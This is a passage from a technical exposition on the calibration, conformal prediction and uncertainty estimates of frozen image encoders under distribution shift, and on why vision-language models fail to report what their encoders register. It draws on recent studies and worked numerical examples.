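Even if a given photograph is equally good evidence of a pedestrian in both cities, the weights $P(x \mid z)$ can differ. System B gave 80% for a set of images that was half daytime, for which the right figure was 96%, and half night, for which it was 64%. If another camera takes three quarters of such images at night, the right figure for the set is 72%. A readout that gives 96% for the day images and 64% for the night images would stay calibrated on both cameras, but this requires an encoder that distinguishes day from night. A more detailed representation can therefore make calibration less fragile, but it can't guarantee calibration.

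Temperature scaling could not raise the 30% to 60%, even with labels from the new city. With two classes, 30% corresponds to a logit difference of $\ln(3/7) \approx -0.85$. Dividing a negative number by a positive temperature leaves it negative, so the result is always below 50%. Reaching 60% requires adding a constant to the logit difference.

### How calibration changes under shift

Underconfident networks can become better calibrated when images are damaged. As Hekler and colleagues blurred or otherwise damaged ImageNet photographs more severely, expected calibration error (ECE) fell for the three recent networks they tested and rose for the older ones. For example, a network might state 77% confidence and be right 86% of the time. If damage reduces its accuracy to 75% and its confidence to 74%, the gap shrinks from 9 points to 1 because the network makes more mistakes. Using temperature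 scaling to raise the network's confidence to fit clean images would remove this benefit. For EVA, one of the three recent networks, temperature scaling increased ECE by 0.034 at the highest level of damage.

Artificial damage may not resemble the changes a system encounters in use, so Roschewitz and colleagues studied eight tasks with real shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides with a different stain and wildlife cameras in different places. They trained 420 models, some from random weights and others from encoders such as DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP. They compared five training losses and ten corrections applied after training.

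Classifiers that started from these pretrained encoders were substantially better calibrated under shift, whichever correction they used. Roschewitz and colleagues also compared models of different sizes and attributed the gain to pretraining rather than size. However, they fine-tuned the encoders, so the result doesn't show that a readout from frozen vectors would be as well calibrated.

The correction that helped single models most consistently was adding photographs of textures to the labelled images used to fit the temperature, about one texture for every ten ordinary images. The textures had nothing to do with the task, yet they improved calibration under shift even for medical images. This worked at least as well as a method designed for shifted data. Since no class is right for a texture, the extra images presumably raise the fitted temperature and so lower the model's confidence on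 all inputs. That would also explain why calibration on familiar data often got worse.

Averaging the predictions of three models helped too, whichever correction the models used. Scaling each model's temperature separately before averaging worked best. When combined with averaging, adding textures often made calibration under shift worse.

### Image-text models without a trained readout

CLIP can classify photographs without any labelled examples. Its text encoder turns a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a bicycle", into a vector, and the cosine similarity between that vector and the image's vector is the class's logit. The caption vectors act as the readout's weights, so changing the captions changes the readout.

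An image's cosine similarities to different captions differ very little, so a softmax turns them into nearly equal probabilities. For example, similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.22 become 35%, 33% and 32%. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that probabilities from the raw similarities of CLIP and SigLIP were close to uniform across many datasets, even when the top answer was correct. On Tiny ImageNet, CLIP's raw expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.384.

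CLIP also learns a scale for its similarities during training, equivalent to a temperature of about 0.01. With that scale, the same three similarities give probabilities of 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.03%. A fixed temperature of 0.01 gave the lowest ECE on several of the datasets that Li and colleagues tested, so the underconfidence comes from using the raw similarities without the scale people normally apply. They also warn that a temperature tuned on labelled source data often fails to transfer to shifted data, but they offer this as motivation for their own method, which needs no labels from the new data, rather than as an experimental result. Their method chooses the temperature that brings CLIP's probabilities closest to those of a classifier trained for the task. It reduced ECE on Tiny ImageNet to 0.061 but raised it on handwritten digits from 0.027 to 0.073.

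CLIP is fairly well calibrated on ordinary benchmarks when it uses its learned scale. Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, split the classes of 11 datasets into two halves and measured a mean ECE of 0.036 on one half and 0.044 on the other. They then examined CoOp, which keeps both of CLIP's encoders frozen and uses 16 labelled images for each class in one half to learn a few artificial words to put before each class name.

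On those classes, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 81.0%. On the other half, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 68.3%, and ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.125 because the model had become overconfident. Only the caption vectors had changed, not the image vectors, so one representation can support both a well-calibrated readout and a poorly calibrated one.

A temperature fitted after tuning reduced the error on these new classes to 0.095, still twice the original. With two other tuning methods, it raised the error, from 0.058 to 0.073 and from 0.037 to 0.052. Sharifdeen and colleagues had more success by keeping the average and spread of the caption vectors close to CLIP's original ones during tuning and controlling the gaps between logits. With CoOp, this gave an ECE of 0.048 on the new classes.

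### Satellite images under cloud

The most direct test of readouts from frozen encoders uses satellite images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) reviewed 152 papers on foundation models for satellite data and found none that reported a measure of calibration. It then tested 16 encoders: eight trained on satellite or aerial images, seven trained on ordinary photographs, and an untrained baseline that compares images with randomly chosen patches.

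For each encoder, they trained a linear probe on each of four classification datasets. They chose the probe's settings for accuracy alone and reserved 400 clean images to fit a temperature. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity, without refitting anything. The results below are averages over the four datasets, without temperature scaling and with the damage at severity level 3.

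| Encoder | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | ECE, cloud | ECE, noise | ECE, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 (photographs) | 87.0% | 0.020 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Swin-Tiny (photographs) | 83.5% | 0.064 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Panopticon (satellite) | 88.1% | 0.023 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| TerraMind (satellite) | 86.9% | 0.027 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Untrained baseline | 73.9% | 0.039 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
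| Mean of 8 satellite encoders | 84.7% | 0.034 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Mean of 7 photograph encoders | 83.9% | 0.038 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

More accurate encoders were not reliably better calibrated. The baseline was about ten points less accurate than the trained encoders on clean images but had almost the same ECE. The accuracy and calibration rankings agreed moderately within most conditions, but hardly at all under the heaviest noise.

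Results on clean images were even worse predictors of calibration on damaged ones. Lehmann and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs of encoders that keep their order minus the share that swap. The ECE rankings on clean images and under level-3 cloud had a $\tau$ of 0.07, meaning that only about 54% of pairs kept their order, where chance would give 50%. Clean accuracy rankings predicted ECE under cloud somewhat better, with a $\tau$ of 0.27. These values are imprecise because there were only 16 encoders, but agreement declined with severity for all three kinds of damage.

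Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under level-3 cloud and 15% under full cover. Low accuracy is unavoidable when cloud hides the ground, but a readout would still be calibrated if it gave only base rates, like System A. Almost all of these readouts instead became overconfident. Declining to answer on the least confident 10% of images improved accuracy less as the damage grew, and eventually not at all.

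The temperature fitted on 400 clean images didn't help. Under level-3 cloud, mean ECE rose from 0.400 to 0.403 for satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the others. Swin-Tiny had been the best-calibrated encoder under that cloud, but its ECE rose by 0.069. This suggests that its error there had been low because it was underconfident on clean images, like the recent networks Hekler and colleagues studied. Averaging five probes helped some encoders, but large errors remained. A Gaussian-process probe, which averages over many possible readouts, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

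Fewer labels also made calibration worse. When Lehmann and colleagues trained the probes on 1% of the data instead of 75%, the accuracy ranking stayed similar ($\tau$ = 0.75), but the ECE ranking changed a lot ($\tau$ = 0.28). This matters because engineers often choose a pretrained encoder when they have few labels.

In five other datasets, the task was to label every pixel, for instance as building or background. The readout was a small convolutional decoder that combines vectors from four layers, and ECE counts each pixel's label as a separate statement. Under sensor noise, the agreement between the ECE ranking on clean images and the ranking on noisy ones fell from about 0.57 at level 1 to about 0.05 at level 3. At the highest level, ECE was on average 8.3 times its clean value for the satellite encoders and 7.3 times for the photograph encoders. Lehmann and colleagues didn't try temperature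 scaling on these datasets.

Encoders pretrained on satellite images were no better calibrated than those pretrained on photographs and had larger errors on damaged images, but the two groups also differ in architecture and size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Training on photographs also commonly includes blurred and recoloured copies, which may prepare an encoder for such damage. Lehmann and colleagues stress that they measured each encoder together with its probe, and a different readout might behave differently. They also suggest that the vectors could help detect damage that the stated confidence doesn't reflect.

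*CRS-Bench* found a similar failure in medical encoders, where damage to the images could make the probabilities miscalibrated even when the ranking of cases remained useful. Over 43 combinations of encoder and dataset, the loss of discrimination and the loss of calibration had a correlation of only 0.63. The loss of calibration varied in size, and on a collection of chest X-rays ECE never rose by more than 0.038.

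### Conformal prediction

Instead of correcting a probability, *conformal prediction* outputs a set of answers that should contain the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. It works as follows:

1. Take $n$ labelled calibration images that played no part in training.
2. Give each a score that is high when the readout assigned a low probability to the true class. The simplest is $s = 1 - p_{\text{true}}$.
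3. Sort the scores. For a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, let the threshold $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest score, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. With 99 images and $\alpha = 0.1$, it is the 90th.
4. For a new image, output every class whose score is at most $\hat q$.

If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 20%. For the street photograph with probabilities of 63%, 23% and 14%, the output is "pedestrian or cyclist".

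The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image is equally likely. Random draws from one population satisfy this condition. Ignoring ties, the score of the new image's true class is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores. It therefore has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the true class. This reasoning doesn't depend on the probabilities being accurate, so the guarantee holds even for a badly calibrated readout, although a poor readout needs larger sets.

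Exchangeability fails in the second city. With a threshold of 0.5, the output for the vector with a 30% chance of a pedestrian is "no pedestrian", which is true in seven of ten such scenes in the first city but only four of ten in the second. How much coverage a system can lose overall depends on how far the distribution of true-class scores has moved. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) restates a bound based on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distance is 0.05, a 90% guarantee can fall to 85%. The bound is hard to apply because computing true-class scores for new images requires their labels.

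Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, measured how much coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the true class, frozen versions of CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP lose under shift. They used 25,000 ImageNet photographs to set thresholds for 90% coverage, with a score that adds up the probabilities of the true class and all classes ranked above it. Coverage was still about 86% on ImageNet-Sketch, which shows the same thousand classes as drawings. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs selected because classifiers fail on them, coverage was 82% for CLIP and 65% for OpenCLIP.

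Coverage averaged 86%, but it was much lower for some classes. It was below 70% for 10–12% of the classes of drawings, which would almost never happen by chance if the true rate were 90%. For the worst classes, the sets never contained the right answer. Even on ordinary photographs, CLIP-like models had a worst-class coverage of about 20%. Coverage can be this low for a class because the guarantee applies only to the average over all images.

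Setting a separate threshold for each class raised the worst class's coverage on photographs to between 52% and 55%, but did not fix the low coverage on drawings. The threshold that suited a class's photographs had little relation to the one its drawings needed. Sharma and Dutta could not predict the failing classes from the photographs either. For CLIP, a class's coverage on drawings had a rank correlation of 0.70 with its accuracy on drawings and 0.14 with its accuracy on photographs. Setting the coverage target at 99.9% raised the coverage of CLIP's worst class to only 31%, and the prediction sets then contained an average of 453 of the 1,000 classes.

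Some methods adjust the threshold using unlabelled images from the new setting. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the classifier's guesses as labels, replacing some at random where the classifier is uncertain. This reduced the loss of coverage on small images such as handwritten digits, but made the prediction sets larger. Sharma and Dutta tried another such method on the drawings. It restored average coverage to 89–90%, but coverage for the worst class stayed at zero. Only labelled drawings of every class helped substantially, and they raised the worst class's coverage to 75%, still short of 90%.

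## Can a representation signal that it is unreliable?

Images from a camera in a new city come without labels, so it would help if the encoder supplied with each vector a number $u$ that is high when answers based on that vector are likely to be wrong.

Kirchhof (2024), in *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision*, gives the example of a photograph of a penguin that could equally well show a seal or a beaver. This ambiguity causes *aleatoric* uncertainty, which more training cannot remove. Such ambiguity is common in ImageNet-1k, the standard thousand-class version of ImageNet, where people disagree about the class of 29.9% of the images. A photograph can also be unfamiliar, which causes *epistemic* uncertainty. A sharp close-up of a penguin is easy for people to identify, but it would be unlike anything in the training data of an encoder trained only on street scenes.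 More training would help in this case.

A car should respond differently to an ambiguous image than to an unfamiliar object. If a dark shape between two vans could be a pedestrian or a bin, "pedestrian, 50%" may be a calibrated report, and the car should slow down and take another picture. If the shape is a kind of vehicle that never occurred in training, another picture gives another unreliable vector, and the readout's probabilities are based on frequencies in scenes without such vehicles.

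### Where a warning could come from

An ordinary encoder maps a blurred photograph to a single point, just as it does a clear one. A *probabilistic embedding* is a distribution over vectors instead. For vectors $z$ of length 1, a common choice is

$$p(z \mid x) \propto e^{\kappa\, \mu \cdot z},$$

where the network computes both the centre $\mu$ and the concentration $\kappa$ from the image $x$. A small $\kappa$ means a wide spread. One training method, MCInfoNCE, needs no labels. It draws sample vectors from the distributions for two crops of the same photograph, and adjusts the network so that these samples lie close together and far from samples for other photographs.

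Kirchhof and his co-authors proved that this can recover the right spread. In their model, a process that loses information turns a hidden vector into an image, so several hidden vectors could have produced the same image. The training loss is lowest only when the predicted distribution equals the true distribution of hidden vectors given the image, up to a rotation of the whole space. Such an embedding would be calibrated, since a region with 80% of the predicted probability would contain the true vector 80% of the time. The proof assumes that the true distribution has the same single-peaked shape as the predicted one, but a photograph that could show either a penguin or a seal seems to need two peaks. In simulations, the method tolerated several violations of its assumptions. Nobody can observe the hidden vector behind a real photograph, so Kirchhof tested the method on real images by comparing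 the predicted spread with how much about 50 people disagreed when labelling each image, and found that the two were correlated.

A more direct method is to train a *loss head*, a small network $u$ that predicts the main readout's loss on an image from the vector $z$. Engineers record the actual loss $\ell$ on each training image and train $u$ to minimise $(u(z) - \ell)^2$.

The length of a representation vector can signal unreliability without extra training. A linear readout without a constant term gives logits proportional to the vector's length, so a shorter vector in the same direction gives more even probabilities. If a street photograph gets probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, shortening its vector to a quarter of its length changes them to 48%, 29% and 23%.

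The last candidate is the distance from a new vector to those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance is a popular measure. It compares the vector with the average $\mu_c$ of each class and takes the nearest:

$$D^2 = \min_c\, (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the training vectors vary around their class averages, so a deviation counts more in directions where they vary little.

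### The URL benchmark

Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023), in *URL*, tested whether warnings still work on new collections of images. They trained eleven methods on ImageNet-1k, each with a convolutional network and a vision transformer, and applied them to eight other collections without further training. The new collections have new classes, so the methods give no class probabilities that one could check. The benchmark scores the vectors instead:

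1. Compute the vector and the warning $u$ for every image in the new collection, for instance of birds.
2. Find each image's nearest neighbour among the other vectors.
3. Count the vector as well placed if the neighbour shows the same species, and as misplaced otherwise.
4. Compute the chance that a randomly chosen misplaced vector has a higher $u$ than a randomly chosen well-placed one.

The result is an AUROC, which the benchmark calls R-AUROC, and methods were ranked by their scores on three collections, of birds, cars and products sold online. MCInfoNCE averaged 0.569 and the loss head 0.568, where guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on the classes of the new collections reached 0.68, using the entropy of its class probabilities (how evenly they are spread) as the warning. The vectors transferred much better than the warnings. With the best convolutional network trained on ImageNet,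 the nearest neighbour had the right class 48% of the time, against 54% after training on the new classes. Kirchhof and colleagues concluded that transferable uncertainty estimation was unsolved.

Methods that predict a spread or a loss did best, while ensembles and the entropy of the ImageNet class probabilities transferred poorly. Most models' warnings scored above 0.7 on ImageNet itself, but those scores barely predicted their scores on new collections, with a rank correlation of 0.09. How often a model gave a higher $u$ to a cropped image than to the whole one was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.54.

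The other five collections came with several human labels per image. Models with a higher R-AUROC also tended to give higher warnings to the images that people disagreed about (a rank correlation of 0.80 across models), so the benchmark mostly rewards detecting ambiguity. The researchers tested unfamiliarity separately, by checking whether $u$ was higher on the new collections than on ImageNet, and the methods ranked differently. Spreads and loss heads did less well, while class entropy and vector length did well. Vector length alone had an AUROC of 0.73 in a network trained only on vectors rescaled to length 1. The paper's explanation is that these networks place an image closer to the origin when they detect fewer known features in it. In his thesis, Kirchhof is more cautious about length as a measure of certainty, because researchers now suspect that the link is a by-product of how classifiers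 are trained.

### A loss head for frozen encoders

When the warning and the vectors were trained together, settings that improved the warnings tended to make the vectors worse in 15 of the 22 combinations of method and network. Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, avoided this conflict by freezing the encoder and training only a loss head on its vectors. They could then compute the vectors once and reuse them, which cut the training time for a large transformer from 18 days to under two and a half hours. The faster training allowed them to use ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes.

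They also changed the loss so that, for each pair of images, the head must give a higher $u$, by a margin, to the image with the higher classification loss. Only the order matters, so a $u$ of 3 has no meaning by itself. The researchers accept that the head is uncalibrated, because nobody can match $u$ to the scale of a task's loss before knowing the task. An engineer needs labelled images from that task to turn $u$ into a probability of error.

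The table compares the head with the entropy of the original classifier's 21,000 class probabilities, again by R-AUROC.

| Collection | Loss head | Class entropy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k (used in training) | 0.791 | 0.798 |
| Caltech 101 (objects) | 0.758 | 0.808 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.740 | 0.724 |
| Birds | 0.626 | 0.608 |
| Online products | 0.607 | 0.591 |
| Cars | 0.589 | 0.554 |
| House numbers | 0.495 | 0.524 |

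Kirchhof and colleagues count eleven of twelve new collections as successes, though the lowest of these, plants, scores 0.560. The exception is house numbers. A photograph can show a house front clearly and still leave the digit in doubt, so a single uncertainty estimate per image can't be right for both the house front and the digit. The loss head also adds little information beyond the classifier's own probabilities, but it is much smaller than a classifier with 21,000 outputs and needs no fixed list of classes.

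The head detects ambiguity fairly well. It ranked ImageNet photographs that people found ambiguous above clear ones with an AUROC of 0.701. Blur, noise, grey boxes and strong zoom all raised $u$, and stronger damage raised it more. The nearest neighbour of a pet picture belonged to the wrong breed 22.8% of the time. Refusing the most uncertain 10% of queries in each class reduced this to 19.6%, and also removing the most uncertain 10% of the stored images reduced it to 16.3%.

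The head is useless for detecting unfamiliar images. Its AUROC for distinguishing training images from new collections is 0.503, about chance. The paper presents this as an advantage, since a head that detected unfamiliarity would give every image in a new collection a high $u$, obscuring the differences between them. In a car, this insensitivity would be a hazard, because a sharp picture of an unknown vehicle could get a low $u$.

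### What a loss head can add

The near tie in the table fits a result that Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, proved for yes-or-no questions. A readout that states a probability $p$ already implies an estimate of its own error. If $p$ is correct, the expected squared error is $p(1-p)$. If the true frequency is $q$, the expected error is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)(1-2p).$$

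A loss head can improve on the readout's own estimate only through the last term, which is zero when the readout is calibrated for these images. It is also zero at $p = 0.5$, where the squared error is 0.25 whatever the outcome. System B stated 80% for a set of images in which the correct figures were 96% by day and 64% by night. Its own estimate of the squared error is 0.16 for all of them. A loss head that can detect the lighting from the vector would learn the true values, which are 0.064 by day and 0.256 by night. But a better readout could have used the lighting to state the correct probabilities.

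Gollakota and colleagues show that this holds generally. Finding a loss head that beats the readout's own estimate is about as hard as finding a group of inputs on which the readout is miscalibrated. So a loss head should be redundant in a fully trained classifier, and if it isn't, it shows where to repair the readout. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the result to classifiers that may decline to answer. How close these classifiers come to declining on exactly the right images depends on how well one can forecast their mistakes.

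A loss head can still help if it receives information that the readout lacked. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray model built elsewhere but also has its own patients' histories. A loss head can also help in tasks where the output includes no estimate of its own error.

The theorem concerns one population of images, and a loss head can become unreliable on another. Kondylatos, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation*, applied loss heads trained on ImageNet to satellite and aerial images. The ImageNet vectors transferred about as well as vectors from encoders trained on satellite and aerial images, but the ImageNet warnings were unreliable. Loss heads trained on satellite and aerial images did much better, including in new places and on new tasks such as mapping tree species in Chile. They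 worked best when the new images had a similar ground resolution to the training images, which were at 10 metres per pixel in one collection and 20 centimetres in another. Warnings can therefore become unreliable while the representation is still usable, and this failure can't be detected from $u$ alone.

### Feature collapse

A more basic limit is that no signal computed from the vector can reliably separate inputs whose vectors overlap heavily. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to separate dogs from cats, and their vectors overlapped heavily. Using Mahalanobis distance to distinguish dogs from the familiar classes gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

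Researchers call it *feature collapse* when different inputs, such as a dog and a cat, have the same vector $z$. Then $u(z)$ is the same for both, whether $u$ is a distance, a length, a predicted loss or a spread computed from $z$. The readout will also label the dog "cat" as confidently as it labels the cat.

Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem lies in the vectors by training a linear classifier on vectors of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no detector has in practice. The classifier still couldn't fully separate the two kinds on the harder collections. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method based on the vectors. This claim is too strong, because a linear classifier can miss information that a nonlinear one would find, but the linear classifier already does much better than practical detectors.

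The rest of the gap comes largely from directions that don't help distinguish unfamiliar objects from familiar ones. For example, suppose vectors have 1,000 entries that vary independently with a variance of 1, and an unfamiliar object differs from the familiar ones by 5 in a single entry. The squared distance from the average is about 1,000 for familiar objects and 1,025 for the new one, with a standard deviation of about 45 in both cases, so the AUROC is only about 0.65. Using only the relevant entry would raise it above 0.99, but an engineer who hasn't seen the new object can't know which entry that is. In Li and colleagues' tests, keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the directions that helped with one collection made detection worse on others.

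Low confidence cannot replace distance from the training data as a warning sign, because it measures doubt about which familiar label is right. It flags familiar but ambiguous images and misses unfamiliar ones, such as the dog that looks like a cat. Li and colleagues argue that ensembles, larger models and training on sample outliers do not fix this mismatch. Their main experiments use classifiers trained with labels. An encoder such as DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled photographs, should be more likely to distinguish cats from dogs, though it could still fail to distinguish images that differ only in ways it was trained to ignore.

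### Preserving distances, and the price

One remedy is to prevent collapse during training. Many networks consist of blocks that compute $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If $g$ never stretches a distance by more than a factor $\alpha < 1$, then

$$\|h(x) - h(x')\| \ge \|x - x'\| - \|g(x) - g(x')\| \ge (1-\alpha)\,\|x - x'\|,$$

so two different inputs can't end up with the same vector. *Spectral normalisation* enforces such a bound by limiting how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector. The guarantee weakens with depth. With $\alpha = 0.5$, ten blocks guarantee only a thousandth of the original distance, and a smaller $\alpha$ restricts what each block can learn.

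SNGP, a method from 2020, combines this with an output layer whose variance is larger for images unlike the training images. If $\phi$ is a list of features computed from the vector, and the rows of $\Phi$ are these features for the training images, the variance is

$$\phi^\top (I + \Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi.$$

If $n$ training images share exactly the same feature vector $\phi$ of length 1, and the features of all others are perpendicular to it, the variance at $\phi$ is $1/(1+n)$. This is 0.01 for 99 such images and 1 for none. If the encoder gave a dog the same features as the cat, the dog would also get the cat's variance of 0.01, so the method also needs the encoder to preserve distances.

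The encoder, however, preserves distances between images' pixel values, which are a poor measure of what changed in the scene. In a grey photograph of a million pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, darkening every pixel by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 100. Erasing a faraway pedestrian who covers 1,000 pixels, with a change of 0.5 in each, moves it about 16. Encoders are useful largely because they ignore changes in overall brightness and keep changes like the missing pedestrian, and strictly preserving pixel distances works against that.

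The constraint also has to be there during training, so it can't be added to a frozen encoder. The output layer can be added on its own, but in satellite tests by Lehmann and colleagues, a Gaussian-process probe reduced the error under heavy cloud and tripled it on clean images. In the URL benchmark, SNGP was one of the few methods that helped with both ambiguity and unfamiliarity. But Kirchhof and colleagues let their tuning procedure switch spectral normalisation on or off, so the result isn't clear evidence that preserving distances helps. They add that SNGP has so many settings that their search may have missed better ones.

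### Checking the sensor instead

An engineer might object that checking the pixels is a more direct way to find a dirty lens. The share of pixels at the top or bottom of the brightness scale reveals a bad exposure, flat regions reveal noise, and a patch that stays the same while the car moves suggests that something is stuck to the glass. These checks take little compute, and each alarm comes with a cause that somebody can fix. They also work on the image before the encoder discards information, such as the blur and colour changes that many encoders learn to ignore. A simple brightness check would have caught the darkened food photographs on which Ferdous's small VLM still stated high confidence.

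The objection is right about hardware faults. *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* showed that its loss head responds to blur and noise, but didn't compare it with a direct measurement of either, and there is little reason to expect the loss head to do better than one.

A sensor check measures damage, but the risk of a wrong answer also depends on the encoder and the question. In tests by Odonnat and colleagues, the same speckle noise reduced accuracy about twice as much with AIMv2 as with DINOv3. Blur that makes a number plate illegible may leave a pedestrian easy to see. A sharp, well-exposed photograph can also pass the check when it shows a new kind of vehicle or a woman almost hidden by a van. Trying to detect unfamiliar objects from raw pixels has also worked badly. Li and colleagues note that generative models, which estimate how probable an image is, have assigned higher probabilities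 to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

The two kinds of signal can work together. Gollakota and colleagues argue that outside information makes a loss head worth having, and a camera's exposure time is information of that sort. Even if System B's encoder has discarded the lighting, a readout that also receives the exposure time could tell day from night, provided that engineers fit it on labelled images from both.

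## Do vision-language models say what their image encoders register?

Most of the readouts so far were small functions that an investigator had fitted to one question. In a VLM, a language model serves as the readout for every question a user might type. It has to infer from the wording what to look for, find it in the encoder's vectors and put the result into words, which are all the user sees.

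### From patches to words

Most open VLMs join an existing encoder to an existing language model. An image passes through them as follows:

1. The encoder computes a vector $z_i$ for each patch of the image. An image 224 pixels on a side, cut into patches of 14 pixels, gives 256 vectors.
2. A *projector* converts each vector to the length that the language model uses for words. In many VLMs it is a network with two layers, $h_i = W_2\,g(W_1 z_i + c_1) + c_2$, where $g$ is a simple nonlinear function.
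3. The language model receives the converted vectors in one sequence with the vectors for the words of the question. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* copies information from earlier positions in the sequence to later ones.
4. The vector $h$ at the last position determines the first word of the answer. Every word $k$ in the vocabulary has its own weights $u_k$ and gets the logit $u_k \cdot h$. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

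The image can influence that first word only through what attention carries to the last position. Information the encoder kept can still be lost in the projector or on the way to that position. It can also arrive in a form that doesn't affect the logits.

### One encoder, read in two ways

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of what an image encoder registers is missing from a VLM's answers. It tested four VLMs that combine the language model Vicuna v1.5 with different encoders: DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Each encoder has the same weights inside the VLM as outside it, so changes to the encoder can't explain the missing information. The six tasks come from the benchmarks CV-Bench, BLINK and MOCHI, and depend more on vision than on knowledge.

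- *Depth order* asks which of two marked objects is closer to the camera. For the direct readout, Fu and colleagues trained a depth estimator on the frozen encoder, much as in Probe3D, and compared the average estimated distance in the two boxes.
- Three *matching* tasks show a reference point in one picture and four lettered points in another. The right point is the same spot in the same scene (low-level matching), the same part of a different animal or car (semantic correspondence), or a part with the same function, such as a handle (object affordance). The direct readout picks the point whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to that of the reference point.
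- *Art style* asks which of two paintings resembles a third. If the columns of $F$ are a painting's patch vectors, the matrix $FF^\top$ records which features occur together, wherever they are on the canvas. The readout picks the painting with the closest matrix.
- *3D object awareness* asks which of three or four images shows a different object from the rest. The readout picks the image whose summary vector is least similar to the others.

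Only the depth readout needed training. The results for DINOv2 were:

| Task | Encoder read directly | VLM's answer | VLM's answer, blank image | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth order | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 50% |
| Low-level matching | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 25% |
| Semantic correspondence | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 25% |
| Object affordance | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% | 25% |
| Art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 50% |
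| 3D object awareness | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% | 32.5% |

On low-level matching, the VLM would have done better without seeing the pictures. On depth order, seeing them added less than six points. (The VLM beats guessing even with a blank image, probably because the question names the objects, and a table is often closer than a bookcase.)

The VLMs favored certain answer letters, and the pattern was much the same with a real image as with a blank one. Fu and colleagues measured this bias as the total variation distance between the distribution of letters a VLM chose and the distribution of correct letters. If each of four letters is correct a quarter of the time, a model that always answers "A" has a distance of 0.75. On low-level matching, the distance was 0.494.

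All four encoders lost accuracy on all six tasks. The average loss ranged from 15 points on semantic correspondence to 45 on low-level matching. The ranking of the encoders also changed: DINOv2 was the best on five tasks when read directly, but the VLM built on it was not the best on any. An engineer who chose an encoder by the VLM's scores would probably have rejected DINOv2, even though its vectors carry the most spatial information.

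These VLMs are simple, and by the paper's account only their projectors had been trained to connect images with text. Fu and colleagues therefore also tested Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoder together with the rest of the model. For these models too, reading the encoder directly was generally more accurate than asking the VLM. Pasting several pictures into one, as was done for the first four VLMs, could also have affected the results. When the models received the pictures for 3D object awareness separately, Qwen-VL reached 43.0%, clearly above chance, while LLaVA-NeXT and Phi-3 stayed close to chance, at 34.0% and 32.0%.

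### Tracing the loss

Fu and colleagues tested whether the information is lost inside the VLM. For the three matching tasks and art style, they applied their untrained readouts to the image positions after the projector and after each layer of the language model. The readouts' accuracy mostly held up until the last layer, where it dropped sharply for DINOv2 on object affordance and art style. With the ImageNet encoder, the art-style readout was even more accurate late in the language model than at the encoder, but the VLM's answers were right only 53% of the time.

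These results make the projector an unlikely cause of the failures on these tasks. They are weaker evidence about the language model, because it forms its answer at the last position, while the readouts were taken at the image positions. Each layer adds to a vector rather than replacing it, so image information can easily survive at the positions where it started. In the counting transformers of an earlier section, a probe could read the count from patch vectors that no longer influenced the output.

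To test whether the wording of the questions was the problem, Fu and colleagues put up to ten trainable vectors in front of each question and fitted them on 1,000 examples, without changing the VLM. One vector helped a little, and adding more hardly helped further.

They then trained one part of the VLM at a time on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting 16.7 million parameters each time. On most tasks, training the language model helped more than training the encoder or the projector. It increased the language model's attention to the marked points, most visibly in layers 4 to 6, and weakened its preference for certain letters. On low-level matching, training the language model reduced the total variation distance from 0.494 to 0.121. Training the projector reduced it only to 0.364, and training the encoder left it almost unchanged at 0.500.

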